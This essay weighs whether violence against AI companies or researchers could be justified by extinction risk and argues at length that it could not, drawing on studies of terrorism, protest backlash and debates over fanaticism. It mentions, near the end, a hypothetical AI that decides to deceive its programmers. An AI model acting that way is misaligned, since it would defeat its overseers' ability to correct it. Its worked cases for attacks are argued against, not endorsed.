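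An attack may also change which company is in front. Suppose an extra year of safety research would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The 20-day delay from the earlier example, which required a whole company to vanish, would then lower it by about 0.055 points. Now suppose the company that inherits the lead is less careful, which raises the probability by half a point. An 11% chance of that would cancel the gain. These numbers are also invented, but the problem is real, because when the leading companies are a point or two apart, a small disruption is enough to change which of them reaches superintelligence first but hardly affects the date.

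## What violence does to a cause

In the worked example, an attack did more harm than good once the chance of a small backlash passed 1%. There have been too few attacks over AI to measure that chance. But political scientists have counted how often violent movements get what they want, and psychologists have tested how people react when they read about violent protest. Their results help us judge whether anyone could reasonably put the chance below 1%, though they don't give an exact value for the backlash term.

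### How often violent campaigns succeed

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compares the demands of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what they got. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. Abrahms scored generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting violence with every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped. Including what he calls "limited" successes as well raises the rate to 17%. Economic sanctions, which few people think of as powerful, work 34% of the time, according to the main study he cites.

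All three successes concerned territory. Hezbollah drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon twice, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka, which the army took back in 2009. Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three of eight cases, while groups that wanted to transform or destroy a society failed in all 22. The choice of targets mattered even more. The successful groups mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets, and no group that mainly attacked civilians, a category that includes AI researchers, executives and guards, achieved any of its objectives.

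Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology that people infer what someone wants from the effects of what they do. If a boy sees his mother close a door and the room becomes quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. Similarly, people who see a group killing civilians conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it says, and they see no point in making concessions to it. An attack on an AI researcher would also be a poor way to seek an international treaty, because most people would conclude that the attacker hates AI researchers.

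The sample contains only groups that were still active after 2001, so it leaves out any group that won and disbanded earlier. This probably makes violence look less successful than it was. RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, is much larger and avoids this problem because it includes groups that were active at any point between 1968 and 2006. Of its 648 groups, 268 had ended by 2006, and the main result is that 10% of those 268 ended in victory. That is about 27 groups, or 4% of all 648, though some of the 244 that were still active may have won later.

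Of the groups that ended, 43% did so by joining the political process and 40% because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Some groups that settled presumably got part of what they wanted, so the 10% victory rate understates how often groups gained something. But Jones and Libicki found that the groups most likely to settle had narrow goals, which they could often achieve without violence. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. A lone attacker or a handful of friends would be at the very bottom of that scale.

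Neither study compares terrorism with what the same groups could have done instead. Perhaps weak groups turn to terrorism because they are already losing. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna, 2015) makes a fairer comparison, between rebel groups in civil wars from 1989 to 2004 that systematically and indiscriminately attacked civilians and those that did not. The groups that used terrorism were less likely to win or to reach a negotiated settlement, although their wars lasted longer. Terrorism seems to have helped them survive but not succeed. The two sets of groups may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and civil wars are very different from disputes over technology.

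The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or create a separate state. A campaign counted as a success if it had a visible effect on the outcome and reached its stated goal within two years of ending. 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. A count that extends the data to 565 campaigns puts the rates at 51% and 26%, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* (2020).

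Stephan and Chenoweth's explanation is that more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, and that a government loses support when it attacks peaceful people. Where governments responded with force, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. They also expected soldiers and police to change sides more often when protesters were peaceful, but their test found no significant effect.

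They also admit that their data probably favour nonviolence, because a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first month may leave no record. They asked experts to name failures missing from the data, which may have caught some of these. However, violence gets a similar advantage. Their main source for violent campaigns was a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it would leave out a small group whose members all went to prison after one attack. The 26% success rate for violent campaigns is therefore the rate among campaigns that had already grown into wars.

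### What violence does to public opinion

Anyone who wants governments to restrict AI needs public support, so it matters how people respond to violent protest. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favourable to the cause, by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25) relative to a comparison group. The average person who read about nonviolent protest was therefore more favourable than about 60% of that group.

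Violent protest had an estimated effect on support of d = −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, which is compatible with a small loss of support, no change or a small gain. These experiments are weak evidence that violence turns people against a cause, but much better evidence that activists who choose violence give up the support that peaceful protest would have won.

Violent protest can also move voters towards the other side. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people at home, and April rain shouldn't otherwise affect how people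 vote in November. He estimated that the riots moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. Nonviolent protests also led newspapers to write about civil rights, while violent ones led them to write about crime and disorder.

The wide range shows how imprecise the method is, and other riots had different effects. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found a marked liberal shift, apparently because the riot led more Black and white residents to register and vote. Violence can bring sympathetic people to the polls as well as hostile ones. But in Los Angeles, a large local population shared the rioters' grievance and could vote on it within weeks, whereas an attack on an AI company would have no comparable group of sympathetic voters.

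*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides the most important evidence against the view that violence only causes backlash. A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate, people read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants expressed more support for the moderate group, even though its description was the same. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, and participants identified with it more.

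This evidence gives some support to the argument that an arsonist could help peaceful AI safety organisations by making them look reasonable. The experiments were large, one was preregistered (the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance), and the result is plausible. However, participants gave their opinions straight after reading a short description that clearly separated the two groups. They had no victim to mourn, police investigation to follow or politicians telling them that the groups were really the same.

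*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), an earlier paper co-written by two of the same researchers, found across six experiments that people gave less support to movements that used extreme protest, such as vandalism or blocking roads. In five of the six, people also gave less support to the movement's central aim. This is compatible with the result above, because someone can come to prefer the moderate group to the radical one while caring less about the issue both groups work on.

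Chenoweth and Schock (2015) looked for the radical flank effect in 106 past campaigns that were mainly nonviolent. A simultaneous armed struggle did not directly make a campaign more likely to succeed. Campaigns with one also tended to attract fewer participants, and those with fewer participants succeeded less often. So the benefit seen in the experiments either doesn't occur in real conflicts or is offset by lower participation.

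Campaigners may also be able to get the benefit without hurting anybody. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked a motorway around London. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The protest was disruptive and sometimes illegal, but it attacked nobody. If AI campaigners need another group to make them look moderate, a disruptive but peaceful one can do so at far less risk.

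### What people say about violence now

Recent surveys suggest that an attacker can't count on public support. Researchers at UC Davis have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022, and their director, Garen Wintemute, says that people who promote violence "do not have the public's support" and may suffer politically (UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*). The group also reports in a preprint that support for political violence fell in mid-2026.

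According to Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026), many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the person they consider most harmful to the country. So some people would probably cheer an attack on an unpopular technology executive. But enjoying an enemy's suffering takes no effort and doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Someone could cheer the attack without having an opinion on whether the United States should sign a treaty with China.

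GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a study from this year that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. The fear may not cause the support, since distrust of institutions, for example, could produce both. Far more people also say in surveys that violence is acceptable than ever hurt anyone. But the finding suggests one way an attacker could misjudge the public. Someone who spends their time among people frightened of AI will probably hear more approval of violence than they would elsewhere, and may think the general public shares it.

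### Objections to the evidence

Overthrowing a dictator is very different from getting a government to regulate a technology. Stephan and Chenoweth left out the US civil rights movement because it was a social campaign that did not aim to replace the government, yet it is a better model for AI policy than most of the campaigns they included. This is a good objection, and it means nobody should tell AI campaigners that peaceful protest has a 53% chance of working. But it doesn't support violence, because the 26% success rate for violent campaigns comes from the same kind of conflict, and anyone who rejects one figure has to reject the other. Abrahms did count policy objectives, and the success rate he found for violence was lower than 26%.

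The history of the field is evidence against the publication bias that some readers on LessWrong suspect. They suggest that a scholar who found that violent protest works would struggle to publish it, which could be true of some work. But Abrahms was arguing against what he called the prevailing view among political scientists, that terrorism is effective. The political scientist Robert Pape had credited six of eleven suicide campaigns with winning significant policy changes, and Abrahms objected that Pape counted small concessions, such as the release of a prisoner, as victories. The papers on the Los Angeles riot and on radical flanks also appeared in respected journals. And if researchers were withholding results favorable to violence, the pooled experiments would probably show more damage than −0.04.

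Violence has also succeeded on a large scale. The American revolutionaries won independence, Parliament defeated Charles I, and the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. Anyone who accepts the 26% must accept that violence sometimes works. But these revolutionaries had armies, and each group wanted to govern one country, so they could stop fighting once they controlled it. A group that took over one country to stop AI research would still face AI companies in other countries. One LessWrong commenter mentions the Weathermen, American militants of the 1970s. Some of them later became university professors, but the revolution they wanted never happened.

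Surveys may also miss the effects of intimidation. A frightened executive could change course without the public becoming any more sympathetic, and frightened critics may keep quiet. There is evidence for this from anti-abortion violence, whose perpetrators, like people who fear AI, believed they were preventing deaths on an enormous scale. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2011) examines more than 300 acts of extreme violence against abortion providers in the United States between 1973 and 2003. The violence reduced abortions in the areas where it occurred, but many women travelled to providers elsewhere, so the overall effect was much smaller. AI companies can also move their work elsewhere, and more easily than patients can travel.

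In the same campaign, the backlash reached activists who had hurt nobody. In 1993 an anti-abortion activist murdered a doctor in Florida, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting access to clinics. The law punishes force and threats, but it also makes it a federal crime to block a clinic's entrance peacefully, so activists who had relied on sit-ins lost one of their main tactics. The murder was not the only cause, since the blockades had themselves annoyed legislators, but it made the bill much harder to oppose.

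The public may not separate a violent faction from the rest of the AI safety movement as readily as it does with environmentalists. A LessWrong commenter points out that radical environmental groups have burned property without doing obvious harm to mainstream climate organisations, and the radical flank experiments support this to some extent. But environmentalism is an old movement with millions of supporters, and most people know a peaceful environmentalist. Far fewer have met an AI safety researcher. Critics such as Dossier also claim that fear of extinction itself leads to violence. If people accept that claim, a peaceful organisation can't separate itself from an attacker just by condemning the attack, because the organisation shares the belief that supposedly caused it.

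### How a backlash could make AI more dangerous

An attack that loses public sympathy would raise the probability of extinction only if it changed what companies or governments do. People in the AI safety community who oppose violence have described many ways this could happen. Researchers have measured parts of some of them in other movements, but nobody has measured any of them for AI, so they are predictions of varying quality.

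The prediction with the most evidence is that an attack would stigmatise the cause, letting critics dismiss every argument about AI risk as extremism and leading journalists to write about the suspect, the victim and the police instead of the technology. Wasow measured a similar shift in newspapers, and Feinberg and colleagues measured the loss of support in experiments. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that some moderate groups might gain. On balance, stigma seems likely but uneven, since an organisation that people already know and trust could survive it where a new one might not.

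Attacks can stay in people's minds for much longer than a month, at least when they belong to a familiar series. Research by Amélie Godefroidt, Micha Germann and Fernando Mendez, reported on the political science blog The Loop in September 2026, suggests that Islamist attacks affect political attitudes in Western democracies as much as they did two decades ago. There has been no such series of attacks against AI research, so the public might well forget a single incident, but each further attack would make that less likely.

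The prediction that violence would reduce a cause's access to officials has not been tested directly. A legislator who meets an AI safety group takes a small political risk, which would grow if voters associated the group with violence. Officials might cancel briefings or postpone hearings, and the people still advising them would be those least worried about catastrophe. This could happen quietly, since officials seldom have to explain why a meeting never took place. An attack might also make some officials curious about what had frightened the attacker, but they could read about the issue without meeting the group, and career politicians have stronger reasons to avoid being seen with people linked to violence.

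A third prediction is that AI companies would become more secretive. They could cite the safety of their staff when they refused outside audits, stopped publishing research or restricted visitors. Colleagues might see employees with doubts as a security problem. The public learned of the fears behind Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's public agreement only because both felt able to speak, and warnings like theirs could be lost. Companies need to protect their staff, and most precautions, such as guards at the door, do nothing to hide a dangerous model. A threat of violence would justify some secrecy, but the worry is that companies would also use it to excuse secrecy that their staff's safety doesn't require.

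There may be an early sign of this. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that the company was building a way to monitor its opponents. This is one trade-press report, and there is no good evidence that any attack prompted the reported work. A company might monitor activists for many reasons, including ordinary public relations. Still, peaceful campaigners who believe a company is tracking them may be slower to organise a protest or talk to one of its employees.

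A related danger is securitisation, in which AI becomes a matter of national security and defence and intelligence agencies make the decisions in private. An attack on an AI company makes the critics look like the threat and the company like something the state must protect, which gives officials a reason to investigate activists and guard laboratories. Some people who fear AI might want securitisation because governments tightly control other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. But an attack gives officials no new reason to think that AI is dangerous, so there is little reason to expect it to lead to similar controls.

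Payment firms, web hosts and owners of meeting halls might go further than the government and refuse to deal with AI safety groups at all. Cautious researchers might leave the field to avoid the association with violence. Staff at AI companies might rally around an injured colleague and stop listening to critics. Boards might prefer leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation, and leaders who feared for their lives might hurry to finish a powerful system in the hope that it would protect them. An opponent could stage an attack and blame it on people who fear AI. These predictions range from quite likely, such as staff rallying around a colleague, to far-fetched. They also aren't independent, so it would be wrong to add up their probabilities as if each were a separate danger.

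Any agreement to stop the development of superintelligence would have to include both the United States and China, and each would need to believe that the other was negotiating in good faith. The most serious prediction, made by some opponents of violence, is that China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would immediately stop dealing with any movement linked to such violence. This is a guess about how a secretive government would behave, and official talks might continue as before, since the two governments negotiate with each other and not with activists. Unofficial contacts are more fragile, because scientists from the two countries can discuss AI risk only while both governments consider it a respectable subject, and either government could end these meetings without announcing it.

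Even a small effect on the negotiations would do as much harm as the backlash in the worked example. Suppose that an agreement between the two countries would cut the extinction probability from 10% to 5%. If an attack made that agreement two percentage points less likely, a change too small for anybody to notice, it would raise the extinction probability by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 percentage points, or 8.3 million expected deaths.

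## Is a tiny chance of saving everyone enough?

Someone could accept that one attack would change very little and still think it worthwhile, because even a minute chance of saving everyone would outweigh any harm. Suppose the attack would lower the probability of extinction by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). With 8.3 billion people now alive, that would save 0.0083 lives in expectation, so an attack that killed one person would do about 120 times as much harm as good. If the reduction were one in a billion, the attack would save 8.3 lives in expectation, which is more than the one it took, but only if we ignore the backlash. Justifying an attack with a much smaller chance of success would require counting far more lives than those of everyone now alive.

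### Where the large numbers come from

The usual source for this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom supposed that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years and that each lives for a century, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ (100 million) lives on average.

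Bostrom called this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists larger estimates. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill multiplied the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might spend there, and got 10²⁷ lives for the solar system and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way.

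Even on Bostrom's lower figure, reducing the risk by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives, so the attack that looked absurd now seems to save thousands of people for each one it kills.

### Do people who may never exist count?

Extinction would prevent those 10¹⁶ people from being born rather than killing them, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the same kind of loss. Some hold that making people happy is good but that creating additional happy people is neutral. If they are right, the lives at stake are mainly those of people alive today, and an attack with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them would save too few lives in expectation to justify it, even ignoring backlash.

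Totalists disagree, because they judge an outcome by the total value of all the lives in it, whenever those lives occur. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people. Many readers agree, but you don't have to be a totalist to agree, since extinction would also end every culture and leave every shared project unfinished. The neutral view, on which adding a happy life to the world counts for nothing, also makes it hard to explain why adding a miserable one is bad. So it is reasonable to give future people some weight. Even if each counted only 1% as much as a person alive today, 10¹⁶ of them would count as much as 10¹⁴ people alive today.

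Thorstad grants totalism for the sake of argument but disputes Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk at around 20% this century. If it stayed at 20% in every later century, the expected number of future lives on Bostrom's other assumptions would be 1 billion × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), which is 4 billion. To have a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to cut the risk from 20% to below about two in a million per century. A tiny-sounding reduction in the total risk over a billion years therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk each century.

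Low birth rates may also mean fewer future people. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion future lives, the attack with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone would save 0.03 lives in expectation.

Another paper by the same philosopher, *High risk, low reward*, shows that a high risk in every century limits what anyone can gain by reducing it now. At 20% per century, humanity can expect five centuries, including this one, if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, makes survival two percentage points more likely, which adds an expected 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. At 2% per century, humanity can expect 50 centuries on the same condition, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 1.8%, adds 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 centuries.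 The gain is the same because the higher risk makes the reduction ten times larger but the expected future ten times shorter.

This reasoning depends on the danger continuing. Someone who fears AI may expect that humanity will either lose control of it soon or use it to manage every other threat, a possibility that *High risk, low reward* sets aside. If a 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 centuries of human life. If it falls to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes another reply from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. On Bostrom's assumptions, even a 1% chance of surviving that long gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives. Thorstad shows how much the large numbers depend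 on guesses about distant centuries, but the case against violence should not rest on the future being small.

### The mugger's offer

Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number can also lead to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, to hand over his wallet in return for many times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, since the bigger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life.

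Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky, whose essay against violence is discussed above, invented and named the problem. According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger in his original version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That version is closer to the argument about AI.

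Ten quadrillion is 10¹⁶, which is also Bostrom's number of future lives. A person who multiplies as Pascal did would therefore sacrifice a life for any chance of saving humanity better than one in 10 quadrillion. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic from the story. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it. The case for violence has the same structure, but the reasoner would give up somebody else's life instead of their own money.

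### Why philosophers can't simply dismiss fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain, as long as the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, is one of the view's few defenders. He asks readers which of two charities should get $2,000. One will certainly save a person from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson's own intuition favours saving the person, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

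His simplest argument proceeds in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Another equally small drop in probability also seems worth accepting if the number of lives grows enough. After about 28 million such steps, the probability of saving anybody is below one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, which is fanaticism.

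A person can resist fanaticism by rejecting one of the steps, but Wilkinson argues that they must then accept one of two consequences. Either there is some point at which no number of extra lives could make up for an imperceptible drop in probability, or the choice between two gambles can change when all their stakes grow in the same proportion. He also considers someone who avoids fanaticism by saying that extra lives matter less and less as the world's total value approaches a ceiling. On that view, the value of saving a person today would depend on how close past lives had already brought the world to the ceiling, so someone might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do.

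Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a less settled conclusion using a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

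Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of huge benefits has one of three faults. It may be reckless, their name for something very close to fanaticism. It may be timid, in which case it could rank a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward. A consistent fanatic might therefore neglect AI and give everything to positronium research, if that offered some chance of an infinite reward.

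Calling the argument for violence fanatical is therefore not enough to refute it, since the alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to accept. But these are all theories about which prospects are better, and Beckstead and Thomas don't commit to the view that people should always choose the best prospect. Someone who accepts fanaticism has still not shown that it is permissible to kill a person for a tiny chance of saving everyone.

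### Ignoring very small chances

One way to avoid being mugged is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. On this view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity counts for nothing against the harm to the victim. Bradley Monton defends the idea by arguing that people live only once and will never make enough such bets for one to pay off. Nicholas Smith argues that real people can't work with perfectly precise probabilities, so a theory of rational choice must allow them a margin of error around zero.

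The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, ten years of happy life can be described as a single outcome with a probability of one half, or as a vast number of slightly different lives that each have a tiny probability. A person who ignored every outcome below the threshold would value the prospect highly under the first description and not at all under the second. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the range, except to break ties, but they show that this rule is still timid.

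Wilkinson replies to Monton that one person may never see a long shot succeed, but the fate of the world depends on the choices of a great many people, and across all of them long shots can succeed. Against Smith's margin of error, Wilkinson argues that if a person may ignore probabilities below some threshold, then by the same reasoning the threshold needs a margin too, so the person may ignore probabilities up to twice as large, then three times, and eventually all of them.

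A threshold could also discourage useful acts. A post on the EA Forum compares work on existential risk to voting, where one person has little chance of changing the result but nobody thinks voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. It would be convenient to set the threshold between one in a trillion and the probability that one vote decides an election, but it is hard to justify any particular value in that range.

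### Two very different probabilities

Someone can reject fanaticism completely and still want governments to act on a 10% risk of extinction from AI. A 10% probability is not tiny, and households sensibly insure against fires that are much less likely. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss all concern about extinction from AI as a Pascal's mugging, as people sometimes do.

The dispute over fanaticism applies only to the tiny change in risk from one person's act. The argument for violence seems less fanatical than it is because it includes the 10% and leaves out this much smaller number.

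Even a fanatic would have to prefer an average career in AI safety to the attack in this example, because the career reduces the risk ten million times as much, according to the lower of the earlier estimates.

### Fanatics have to count tiny harms too

Even a committed fanatic shouldn't conclude that violence is justified. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by 10⁻¹² saves 10,000 expected lives, and increasing it by the same amount loses 10,000. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and only the harm to the victim remains.

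The fanatic might answer that the attack need only be slightly more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, and mathematically that is correct. If the attack has a 50.01% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49.99% chance of raising it, the expected gain is two lives, which outweighs one death. If those probabilities are reversed, the expected loss is two lives in addition to the victim's. The conclusion therefore depends on a political judgement accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody can make, least of all someone alone and afraid.

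The evidence about backlash greatly weakens the fanatic's case, because someone who refuses to ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world can't ignore a larger chance of making extinction more likely. In the earlier worked example, backlash raised the extinction probability by 0.1 percentage points, or 10⁻³. A one-in-a-billion chance of that backlash is enough to cancel a benefit of 10⁻¹². If the chance is 1%, the expected loss on Bostrom's figures is 100 billion lives, against an expected gain of 10,000.

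*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) answers the original mugging in a similar way. Pascal notices the reward for handing over his wallet because the mugger described it. But there may be many equally unlikely rewards for keeping the wallet that nobody has mentioned, and if these balance the mugger's offer, he can disregard it. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager about believing in God, that some other god might reward disbelief.

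The symmetry may not be exact, since the mugger's promise could be very slight evidence that paying him will bring the reward. There is much better evidence about violence than a stranger's promise, and it suggests that attacks tend to damage the causes they are meant to advance.

A fanatic on the other side can use the same argument. Suppose someone believes that superintelligence is humanity's best protection against pandemics and asteroids, and that critics of AI are delaying it. That person can multiply 10¹⁶ future lives by a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them and make a case for attacking AI safety researchers. Each fanatic would count the other's attack as a loss of thousands of lives, and because both use the same rule and the same number of future lives, neither can use the multiplication to show who is right.

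The same uncertainty affects peaceful efforts to reduce risk. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth. People could also use it to send an asteroid towards Earth, and some leading writers on existential risk think that researching it would be a bad idea. A letter to a legislator could backfire too. But if nobody can tell whether the letter raises or lowers the risk, its writer has lost only an hour, while an attack whose effect on the risk is equally unclear injures or kills somebody for no expected benefit.

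## Can the person doing the sum be trusted?

Even a correct expected-value formula gives a bad answer if the estimates put into it are bad. A person considering an attack usually makes those estimates alone and often in fear, so there is reason to expect them to be unusually bad.

### How far informed people disagree

Well-known researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction cover most of the range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% for Yudkowsky, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Some of the listed figures are for outcomes other than extinction. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, but in a 2023 post Christiano gave that number as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its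 future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%.

Discussion doesn't reliably bring the estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) worked in teams and competed for prizes. The organisers hoped the two groups' estimates would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. Kauk puts the gap at roughly a factor of ten.

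In May and June 2026 the same institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030 the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Extinction must be less likely than that, so someone who feels they have to act this year because no time is left is far from the middle of expert opinion. But opinions change quickly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

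Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at about 50%, ten times the median for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since worried people are more likely to attend, and partly to a change in the question and two years of progress in AI. Someone who forms their view at gatherings like this will probably give a higher estimate than they would if they had formed it elsewhere.

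The researchers' 5% median has held up well. In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey behind it, Katja Grace reports that several wordings of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave 5%. This is good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but they could all be wrong. Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* of "baseless speculation" that specifies no mechanism. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate. Grace doesn't think the forecasts are highly reliable either. She recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for urgent analysis, and often prefers that to acting on the exact numbers.

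A rough estimate of 5% or 16% can still be a reasonable basis for supporting a law, because legislators with different estimates debate the law before they pass it and can amend it afterwards. An attacker acts only on their own estimate. If they attack because they put p at 95%, their estimate is higher than those of at least 95% of the surveyed researchers.

Experts disagree about p partly because they disagree about how governments and other institutions will respond to AI. An attack would affect the risk mainly through those responses, so the disagreement extends to how much an attack would change the risk. A defender therefore can't avoid the disagreement by answering that only the change in risk matters, not its level.

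### Why a convincing case for murder is a warning sign

Yudkowsky wrote two essays on this problem in October 2008. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from the theory that people who seized power in the distant past often benefited from it, whatever reasons they gave. Evolution may therefore have given their descendants a tendency to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. A revolutionary can be honest about their motives and still repeat this pattern, which Yudkowsky calls running on "corrupted hardware".

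Nobody can detect this fault by asking how certain they feel, because the fault affects what they feel certain about. So Yudkowsky recommends the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". The wording is deliberately paradoxical because, if the rule covered only murders that *seem* to help the tribe, a would-be murderer could reply that this one really would.

People who break the rule whenever their own calculation favours doing so do more harm overall than people who keep it, so even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to keep it. Many philosophers also think killing is wrong in itself, which is a separate argument.

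In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky compares a person who has found a good reason for a terrible act to someone choosing a lottery ticket. Some ticket wins, but that doesn't justify buying any particular one. Similarly, a murder may save the world in some situation, but the person contemplating it can't reliably know that they are in that situation. He adds that some kinds of acts are "black-swan bets", which may turn out well several times and then go disastrously wrong for a reason the person never considered.

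Yudkowsky argues that redoing the calculation with these dangers included doesn't remove the problem, because the same mind does it both times. He imagines programmers building an AI that decides it ought to deceive them. They would want it to shut down automatically at that point, because the fault that led to the decision could also corrupt any attempt to reconsider it. He has also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want to permit themselves more.

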